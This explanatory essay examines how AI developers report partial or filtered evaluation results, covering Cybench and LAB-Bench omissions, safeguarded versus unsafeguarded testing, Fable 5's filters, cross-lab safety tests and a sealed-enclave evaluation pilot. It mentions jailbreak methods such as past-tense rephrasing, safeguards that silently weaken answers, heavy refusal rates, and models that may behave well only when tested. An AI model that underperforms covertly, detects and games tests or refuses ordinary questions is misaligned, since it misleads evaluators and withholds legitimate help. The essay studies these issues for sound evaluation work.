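Ruling out an ability is harder than demonstrating one because a failure may be due to the test. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. But its performance was still improving at the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic describes their results as a lower bound. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the model can't attack industrial systems.

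In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic similarly distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Most of Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations are rule-out evaluations, so missing tasks matter more in them than in a table of coding scores.

Some of its tests have two cut-offs. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% counts toward ruling out the capability, and a score above 80% counts toward ruling it in. A score in between means more evaluation is needed. The developer in the invented example could treat missing tasks the same way. Its range of 65% to 77.5% includes the threshold, so it should report that the test was inconclusive.

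### When a cautious assumption becomes a reckless one

When OpenAI gave a second, lower coding score for GPT-4.1, it counted the 23 missing tasks as failures. That assumption is cautious when a company is advertising a programming model, but incautious in a test meant to rule out danger, because the model looks safer when the developer runs fewer tasks. A developer that ran none could report 0%. For the hypothetical model, the assumption would lower the score from 74% to 65%, well below the threshold.

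Other choices reverse in the same way:

| Choice | Effect on the ability score | When advertising skill | When ruling out danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unrun tasks as failures | Lowers it | Modest | Incautious |
| Count unrun tasks as successes | Raises it | Boastful | Cautious |
| Count refusals as failures | Lowers it | Modest | Incautious |
| Allow one attempt instead of 30 | Lowers it | Modest | Incautious |
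| Report the best of several model versions | Raises it | Flattering | Cautious |

In its automated tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Anthropic runs several versions of a model, including some with the safety training removed, and reports the highest score on each test. Reporting the best of many variants biases results upward, which exaggerates quality on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena but makes Anthropic less likely to miss a dangerous ability in these tests.

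The same benchmark can be used to show what a model can do and to assess its risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the safety tests that eight AI companies reported for their 2025 models. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-5 could help improve AI systems included the 477-task version of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks could fall anywhere within a range, depending on how it would do on the 23 missing tasks. A customer worried about exaggeration should look at the lower end of that range, while someone worried about self-improving AI should look at the upper end.

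The cautious assumption reverses again in tests of safe behavior, where a high score is reassuring. If a developer tries 45 of 50 jailbreak requests and the model refuses all 45, the cautious assumption is that the other five would have succeeded, which gives an attack success rate of 10%.

### Cybench and its missing challenges

*Cybench* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 40 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Omitting one challenge could matter much more than omitting another, because their difficulty varies widely. The hardest took human teams almost 25 hours. In the original tests, models working without step-by-step guidance solved only challenges that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes.

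Anthropic has repeatedly reported results on part of the set:

| Model | Challenges run | Stated reason for omissions | Published score | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 | Infrastructure and timing | 56% (22 solved) | 55–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | "Implementation difficulties" | 76.5%, within ten attempts | 71–78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | Infrastructure and timing | 82%, per attempt | 80–82% |
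| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | Infrastructure and timing | 93%, per attempt | 86–94% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | Infrastructure | 100%, per attempt | 88–100% |

The scores are based on different numbers of attempts, so they don't form a clean trend. Anthropic announced every omission, but alongside these results it gives only the number of missing challenges, not their names. Outsiders therefore can't check how hard the missing challenges were, though they could for OpenAI's 23 coding tasks.

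The missing challenge probably did not affect Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Each model solved 22 of 39 challenges, so one more could have moved its score by at most 2.5 points. Anthropic also relied on custom challenges it designed to be harder and more realistic than public ones, and the US and UK government AI institutes tested Opus 4 separately.

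Another omission in the same card looks more serious. Anthropic treats attacks on networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk. It built three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each and describes them as its most realistic test of autonomous cyberattacks, but it didn't run Sonnet 4 on them. Its conclusion still covers both models. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 in all five categories of smaller challenges, though, so Opus 4's results on the simulated networks are probably a reasonable guide to the most Sonnet 4 could do.

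Anthropic's conclusion is also hard to refute because the company has no formal danger threshold for cyber abilities. It says it is too uncertain about whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe to commit to one. Because there is no threshold for missing tasks to push a model over, the arithmetic in the invented example doesn't threaten the claim, but the claim is vaguer as a result. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) similarly argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that companies should publish much more of the underlying evidence.

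Claude Opus 4.5's score has changed from card to card. Anthropic first reported 82% on 39 challenges, then 79%, apparently on 37, in the Claude Opus 4.6 card. A chart in the Mythos Preview card shows 89% on 35 challenges. The chart's values appear on a separate web page titled *Cybench*.

The missing challenges can't fully explain the fall from 82% to 79% or the later rise to 89%, assuming that each smaller set was part of the larger one. If Anthropic had first dropped two challenges that the model always solved, the score would have fallen only to about 81%. Dropping two that the model never solved would then have raised the score from 79% to only about 84%, so at least five points of the rise must have another source. Anthropic says it had found grading errors that marked successful solutions as wrong.

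Those errors had made its models look less capable than they were, which is the dangerous direction for an error in a safety test. They also changed Opus 4.5's score by more than the one challenge missing from its original run could have. A reader who checks only how many tasks a developer ran can overlook a larger problem with the grader.

The counts for Anthropic's other cyber challenges are less clear. In the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 15 web and 22 cryptography challenges but scores the models out of 13 and 18, and it gives no reason next to the results. It may have left out some challenges, or it may not have updated the descriptions, which match the totals it used for Opus 4.

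By early 2026 Anthropic was no longer using Cybench to argue that its models were weak. After Opus 4.6's result, it called the benchmark saturated, said that the model's improved cyber skills could help attackers as well as defenders, and added safeguards. Mythos Preview would still have scored 88% if it had failed all five missing challenges, so including them could not have made the model look harmless. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests instead of Cybench, including two based on flaws in real software.

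### Leaving out whole categories

LAB-Bench is FutureHouse's multiple-choice benchmark of biology research skills. Developers use it as a warning sign for biological weapons risk, but they report different parts of it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on four categories: interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google reported all but figure interpretation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI used an open-ended adaptation of the protocol questions for GPT-5. The protocol category is therefore the only one all three developers used, and OpenAI changed its format.

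Anthropic says it chose the four categories it considers most relevant to expert-level biological skill. This defense is reasonable because FutureHouse wrote LAB-Bench to measure research skills in general, and the omitted categories include finding facts in papers and databases. A model that does badly at those could still help someone carry out a dangerous procedure, so including them in an average might hide high scores on the more worrying skills. The defense would be weaker if a developer chose the categories after seeing the results.

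The effect of omitting a category also depends on the rule for combining category results. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to match or beat human experts in all four categories. Opus 4.5 did so in three but fell short on figures, where it scored 69%, so it didn't reach the threshold. If Anthropic had used only Google's three categories, the same model would have reached it.

If a model must beat experts in every category to trigger the alarm, leaving one out can only make the alarm easier to trigger, so Anthropic's use of four categories instead of the full set was cautious. If beating experts in any single category were enough, leaving one out would be incautious because the alarm could miss a model that beat experts only in that category, so readers need to know the rule as well as the list of categories.

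Anthropic was less cautious in choosing tools for this test. It ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, which probably lowered some scores, although it provided such tools in other biology tests.

None of this determined which safeguards Anthropic applied to Opus 4.5. Anthropic used ASL-3, the level meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It argued that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4, based on other evidence, including computational biology tasks, attempts by outside specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and a trial of whether the model helped experts plan how to synthesize a virus.

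Anthropic's overall threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but almost all the tests Anthropic describes concern biology. It runs no specific chemical-weapons evaluations itself and relies on partners for the other areas. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Secrecy is easy to justify for nuclear weapons, but outsiders must then take a large part of the claim on trust, which matters more than the unused parts of LAB-Bench.

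Google left out a larger share of RE-Bench, which tests whether a model can do AI research. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google ran five tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and omitted two because giving the model internet access raised security concerns. Google concluded that the model hadn't reached either of the company's danger levels for AI research. The reason for the omission is sensible, but an AI system doing real research would probably have internet access, so the missing tests may be closer to the situation that worries people.

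### Results from before or after safeguards

A developer can run every task and still get incomplete results by testing a model only with its safeguards or only without them. Suppose one model can complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 90% of the requests at random, so it completes 8%. A second model never refuses but can complete only 8% of the tasks. The two get the same score, but a jailbreak that stops the refusals would raise the first model's score to 80% and leave the second model's unchanged.

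Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely published both kinds of result. The researchers, all at FAR.AI, reviewed safety reports for leading models:

| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Reported, for a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
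| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |

Meta published only one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, saying it had detected no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Even results that developers say come from unsafeguarded models can be ambiguous. Anthropic didn't say how often its low-refusal version refused, and a model that Meta tested for cyber risks "without guardrails" continued to refuse some requests. If testers count those refusals as failures, the model will look less capable than it is.

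Bowen and colleagues tested their proposal on four models. They estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models rarely refuse, then measured how often each model complied with 39 questions that were more openly dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), their summary for a wider audience, sets cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, with a knowledge score of 70–75% and a compliance rate of 50%. o1 had similar knowledge but complied at most 15% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below both cut-offs.

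A company that published only knowledge scores would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky, though o1 was much more likely to refuse. The experiment illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about actual danger, because Bowen and colleagues call the cut-offs arbitrary and knowing chemistry facts is far from being able to make a weapon. With only 39 questions, GPT-4o's compliance rate also has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

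A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, can arguably rest on one kind of result. If it shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability even without safeguards, whether the safeguards work is irrelevant to that danger. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the safeguards is still useful because the developer may need them for a more capable model later. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't show that the original safety case was wrong.

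A low score with safeguards supports a claim of safety only while the safeguards hold. When Bowen and colleagues wrote, Google let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on data of their choice, which they say made its safeguards trivial to remove. Results without safeguards are therefore more useful for judging a claim that a model is below a danger threshold. If the claim is that a product is safe despite a dangerous ability, readers need results both with and without safeguards.

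Reporting in some newer system cards is becoming more useful. Anthropic's biological risk tests of Opus 4.5 included versions with and without safeguards, but it published only the highest score on each test, so readers can't see how much the safeguards affected the results. According to *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post by onyxdigital, Anthropic stated that it had switched the safeguards off for four cyber tests of the later Claude Opus 5. Those scores estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed, not what an ordinary user would get.

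### When a filter blocks the test

Outside testers often have no such choice, because they can use only the version the developer sells. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a safeguarded version of a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Automated filters checked each request before it reached the model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist triggered the filter by asking "What is protein?"

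In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal by default but could have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Testers therefore had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis included them, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, while Vals AI published scores both with and without them. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's help and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

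The higher figure includes another model's answers, and the lower one treats every blocked question as one Fable 5 couldn't answer, so neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The gap shows that Opus 4.8 correctly answered blocked questions that made up almost 38% of the test, and Fable 5 could probably have answered most of them too. The lower figure, 55.56%, is useful to a customer who wants to know what the product will do without a substitute, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that the model lacks dangerous scientific knowledge.

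An average can also hide the effect. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though filters made the model refuse nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity, two of the areas most important to safety. Someone who saw only the index would conclude that the filters hardly mattered.

Testers could at least detect these filters. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic told users at launch about filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. But it also limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI systems. It disclosed this in the system card, originally writing that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as quoted in a comment on Hacker News' *System Card* discussion page.

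An invisible safeguard is a much bigger problem for testers than a refusal. If a model openly refuses 10 of 40 tasks, a tester can count the refusals and calculate the range of possible scores. But if it gives deliberately weaker answers to an unknown number of tasks, these look like ordinary failures, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is bad at AI research, an ability that developers and governments particularly want to track.

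After strong criticism, Anthropic announced the day after the launch that it would make these safeguards visible and send the affected requests to Opus 4.8. It apologized and called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff" in a public reply quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so it would have to block more harmless requests for a while. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in a June 11 changelog entry that its earlier text described the first version of the safeguards. The change lets testers see which AI research tasks Fable 5 didn't answer, but not how well it would have done on them.

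## How can a result be checked while the test stays secret?

The Dose-100 group keeps 40 questions secret, but the model still has to be tested on them. If the group sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer could save them and use them for training. If the developer gives the group a copy of the model instead, the group could leak it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the challenge of mutual privacy, because the developer and the evaluator each have something to protect.

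The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, since anyone can download one and run a secret test on their own computers. Other models can be tested under at least five arrangements, which differ in who sees the questions, who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who grades the answers and who decides what to publish.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret items | Who holds the weights | Who runs the grader | Who decides what to publish |
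|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server run by the benchmark's author | The author, and the developer if it submits answers | The developer, unless it submits the model | The author | The author, though a developer can decline to enter |
| Outside evaluator with a held-out split | The evaluator, and possibly the developer | The developer | The evaluator | The evaluator, within the developer's terms of access |
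| Auditor with controlled access | Depends on the contract | The developer, and sometimes the auditor | Usually the auditor | Depends on the contract |
| Exchange between developers | The company that wrote the test, and possibly the other | Each company holds its own | The company that wrote the test | Each company, in the 2025 exchange |
| Sealed computing environment | The evaluator | The developer | The evaluator, in the 2026 pilot | The parties agree in advance who receives the result |

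A test server that accepts answers, like CritPt's, keeps only the reference answers secret, because the developer has to see the questions to run its model on them. The test's author can't tell whether the model wrote the answers or a person helped. A developer with unlimited submissions could also change one answer at a time, check whether the total score changed, and work out which answers were correct. The author can avoid these problems by running the model as well as scoring its answers. NIST, the US standards institute, scheduled voluntary tests of this kind to begin in August 2026. They use unseen data in a closed-off environment, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

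Developers often report official results alongside scores they calculated themselves. In Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026), the scores on MCP Atlas, a benchmark for agents, come from Scale AI's official leaderboard. Google calculated its models' SWE-Bench Pro scores itself, averaging five runs in an internal version of its own harness. Both kinds of score can be accurate, but only the MCP Atlas scores were published by someone outside Google.

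An outside evaluator such as Artificial Analysis can keep a held-out split and send its questions through the developer's API, the connection that lets other companies' software use a model. The developer's servers then receive every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and a question could still end up in training data by accident.

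The public also has to trust the evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about private evaluations, warns of a conflict of interest when companies that run secret tests also do business with the developers they rank. It adds that an evaluator's expert graders may prefer models trained on that evaluator's data. Neither concern proves that any ranking is wrong, but outsiders can't check for bias without seeing the questions or the answers.

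Auditors may get more than an ordinary customer, such as internal documents, versions without safeguards or the weights. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants to set standards for such audits. Its scheme has assurance levels from limited to very high, and the higher levels require more access and a more comprehensive assessment, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

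The developer usually controls the terms of an evaluation. Torchbearer Community, in *Evaluating AI capabilities*, points out that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the wording of confidentiality agreements. One reply to Gabriel Alfour's *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* rejects his complaint about staff moving between evaluators and AI companies, but gives more weight to his example of evaluators who fear losing API access if they speak out. An evaluator with that fear might report accurately on everything it tested and still avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company.

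### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Some safeguards outside the models would have interfered with the tests, so the two companies loosened them. They looked for problems including sycophancy, self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

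PersonQA had left open how a competitor's models would do on OpenAI's private hallucination tests, and the exchange partly answered this. One test asked for facts about real people, such as birth dates and spouses, and checked them against the public database Wikidata. A response with any wrong detail counted as a hallucination. The Claude models had very low hallucination rates, mainly because they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time across the hallucination tests. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses than the Claude models did, but also more false ones. GPT-4o, an older model without step-by-step reasoning, did best.

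OpenAI also ran SimpleQA without letting the models search the web. Both Claude models declined 33% of the history questions. On music, Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they did answer, Opus 4 was right half the time and Sonnet 4 a quarter of the time. If those figures cover the same questions, the full results for music were roughly as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of attempted |
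|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% | 19% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 14% | 81% | 75% |

Sonnet 4 made fewer false statements than Opus 4 but was less accurate when it did answer. OpenAI found that o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers over the whole benchmark. The large difference in hallucination rates therefore came mostly from how often each model declined to answer, and is little evidence of which model had more knowledge.

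For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions based on StrongREJECT and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating it into another language or phrasing it in the past tense. An automated grader gave each response a badness score from 0 to 1. The main metric, Goodness@0.1, is one minus the average badness score of the most harmful tenth of attempts. o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, and all four resisted the jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

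OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one example, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families, elderly people and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and said the landlord must apply them equally to everyone, but the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, which tends to redirect requests that another model would refuse.

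The choice of measure probably made this worse. Suppose two models resist every attack, but the grader wrongly gives the maximum badness score to 5% of one model's responses and 1% of the other's. Their average scores over all attempts would be 95% and 99%. Over the worst tenth, they would be 50% and 90%, because all the wrongly graded responses fall in that tenth. Measuring worst-case behavior makes sense for safety, but it needs a more accurate grader than an ordinary average does. OpenAI describes the errors without giving a corrected score or an error rate for each model, so readers have to rely on its judgement that the gap came mostly from grading errors.

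That judgement is fairly credible because it favors a competitor. OpenAI also left an advantage of its own out of another comparison, in which users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away answers. Its models accept a separate "developer message" with instructions from the company that builds the product. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI compared the models without the message and mentioned the higher scores separately.

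Some of the tests were built in ways that made them harder for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's red-teamers had found many of the prompts by attacking its own models, and OpenAI then tried them on Claude. It had also developed nearly all of its 13 scheming scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave and then lie about it, against its own smaller reasoning models. A model from another company should find these tests easier, as with the TruthfulQA questions that GPT-3 had failed. OpenAI warns against sweeping conclusions for this reason. The exchange is better evidence of particular weaknesses, such as Claude's vulnerability to past-tense requests, than of which company's models are safer.

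Each developer also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. This discourages unfair criticism, but it may discourage harsh criticism too. Either company could have withdrawn. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

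### The double-blind pilot

OpenAI's test prompts passed through a competitor's API. A year later, Google tried an arrangement meant to keep an evaluator's prompts secret even from the company whose model is being tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on August 27, 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own unreleased prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

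The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the machine's owner can't read. Each chip also holds a secret key, installed at the factory, which it uses to sign a report on the software it is running. The report contains hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the software's files. Changing a single character of the software would change its hash, so someone who knows the expected hashes can detect altered software before sending any secrets.

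PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the two sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, describe seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the prompts and any evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
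3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed report and checks the hashes.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to develop against.
5. Both upload their real material, with trade secrets in the code blacked out if they wish.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
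7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose when they submitted the code.

The enclave is then shut down. In AVERI's test, the enclave ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. MLCommons drew the prompts from a reserve that no model had processed before. They covered dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them.

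OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. That trial used only public material (GPT-2 and a few rows of a biology dataset). The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides used material they needed to keep private.

### What the parties could verify

| Party | What it could check | What it had to trust |
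|---|---|---|
| AVERI | That the enclave reported the expected software | Google's verification service, and Google code that it could not inspect |
| Google | That the evaluator's software could not copy the weights | AVERI's grading, since Google saw neither prompts nor responses |
| The public | The published description of the method | The participants' account of what happened |

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection for AVERI's prompts was weaker than the seven steps suggest. Google's code for running Gemini relies on proprietary components, and rewriting it to use only open ones would have taken too much engineering. Some of it was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't build exactly the same file from it, so they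 also can't fully confirm what a given hash stands for.

Google's several roles add to the difficulty. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. The cloud provider usually has no interest in the contents, but here it was part of Google, and AVERI was hiding the prompts from Google. Google's services also signed and verified the report that AVERI used to confirm the enclave was genuine. There is no sign that Google abused this position, and doing so would have meant risking a scandal to obtain some test prompts. A pilot on another company's cloud, with an independent verification service, would still have been more convincing.

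The signed report doesn't prove that the sealed model is the one customers use. A developer could upload a more cautious version, and the enclave would still run it. An evaluator could check for this by sending the same harmless prompts to the sealed model and the public product and comparing the answers, though a careful substitution might go undetected.

The technical report and the announcements by Google and OpenMined contain no safety scores, and none of the three gives the number of prompts or the share of unsafe responses. They document a method that worked from start to finish, which was the pilot's main purpose, but provide no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

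A score would have been hard to interpret anyway. No model had processed the reserve prompts before, which is ideal for preventing contamination but means there were no earlier results to compare with. AVERI's staff graded the responses, whereas the official AILuminate test uses a group of AI models, as MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains, so AVERI's result would not have been directly comparable with an official grade. Outsiders would also have needed to know whether the prompts were clear and how often two of AVERI's graders agreed, which encryption can't show.

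It is also uncertain whether the method will work for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model, and Google had moved on to Gemini 3.5 by May 2026. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 of them, all sealed and exchanging data over encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues name this as the next step. Citing an NVIDIA article, they put the loss of computing speed at less than 5%, and they say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

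### Does access produce usable evidence?

Under any of the five arrangements, an evaluator may have every permission it wants and still run a bad test, for example one with the ambiguous tasks or broken harness that *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), a Brookings article prompted by AI companies' commitments to admit outside evaluators, sums up this objection in its title.

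Secrecy makes faults in a test harder to find. Suppose the Dose-100 group runs its 40 secret questions in an enclave, and the model scores 65% instead of 75% because four of the reference answers are wrong. The developer can't object because it can't see the questions.

The group can reduce this risk before the test by having outside pharmacists review the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It can also run a few answers known to be right or wrong through the grader. Afterwards, a neutral referee could read the disputed responses without showing them to the developer, and the group could publish questions it no longer plans to use. These measures take time and money, but they let the group keep its secret split.

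An evaluator might also adjust the questions or the grading after seeing the results. Fixing the test in advance guards against this. NIST scheduled the release of its evaluation plan for July 2026, a month before testing was due to start. A group with a secret test can make a similar commitment by publishing a hash of its questions, reference answers and grading instructions. Nobody could reconstruct the questions from the hash, but an auditor could later confirm that the group had used the same files. This would prove only that the test hadn't changed, not that its questions were good.

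The parties also need to agree in advance on what they will publish. Trask and colleagues begin their case for sealed testing with Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, but hiding the prompts would not have stopped Meta from selecting its best score, because it could do so without knowing what voters would ask. A developer could do the same in an enclave by submitting several versions of a model, especially because the parties may agree that only one party receives the result. A contract could prevent this by requiring the parties to publish every version's score by a fixed date and by letting the developer comment on the report but not block it. The contract would also give some protection to evaluators who fear retaliation, although a developer could still refuse to work with them again.

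Even a well-run test supports only a limited claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. A good result in the pilot could have supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely responds unsafely to AILuminate prompts it has never seen, but not the claim that the model is safe in general. MLCommons warns that a good score means only that its test found no critical weakness, and that its prompts are artificial because experts wrote them to be clear-cut and easy to assess.

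Clear-cut prompts may also be easy to recognize as a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well only during tests if it can tell them from real use. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognize the style of a test without seeing its questions beforehand. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. In principle, an enclave could allow this without revealing the weights, if the developer approved evaluation code that recorded the model's internal activity and released only a summary. The pilot covered only prompts and responses.

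## What should a report of a partial result disclose, and what do the rules require?

Most readers will never see a model's internal activity or an evaluator's secret prompts, so they depend on the published report. The Evaluation Cards audit found that published results usually omit even basic settings. Several groups have listed what a report should contain, and some governments now require some of that information by law.

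### The STREAM standard

The most detailed of these lists is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofit groups and AI companies. They call the list version 1 and expect to revise it.

| Subject | What the report should include |
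|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question |
| Test and grading | The number of items, the answer format, the source of the answer key, and details of the grader |
| Running the model | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits |
| Performance | Average or best scores, a margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
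| Comparison | Human scores, or another reference point |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. Information the developer published elsewhere doesn't count, because readers should be able to find everything in one document.

One criterion deals directly with dropped subsets. The developer has to state how many items it ran. If the original test was longer, then for full credit the developer must also state the original's size and explain how it chose the subset. For Dose-100, reporting "72 of 80" would earn half a point. The developer would earn the other half by adding that the full test has 100 questions and that it left out the 20 on interactions because its product has no lookup tool.

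However, the criterion covers only the runs that the developer reports, and it doesn't require the developer to say when it chose the subset. A developer could run all 100 questions, dislike the score, and publish a second run on 80 with a plausible rule for selecting them. McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine's CONSORT guidelines as a successful reporting standard. Under those guidelines, researchers account for patients who entered a trial but are missing from the analysis, and give the reasons. A similar rule for benchmark tasks would make it much harder to hide the first run.

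STREAM also has three criteria for automated graders. To meet them, a developer names the model it used and any changes to it, describes the grading process with an example prompt, and states whether it checked the grades against people or another grader. Under a separate criterion, a developer using someone else's test has to acknowledge and justify any change to the recommended scoring. That would reveal that a short program had replaced the Dose-100 group's grader. But STREAM doesn't require anyone to release a grader, so readers still couldn't work out how much the change affected the score.

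McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only how a test is reported. A developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as the report gives readers enough information to see that the design is bad.

### How three developers' reports compared

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three had helped write the standard. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

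OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders.

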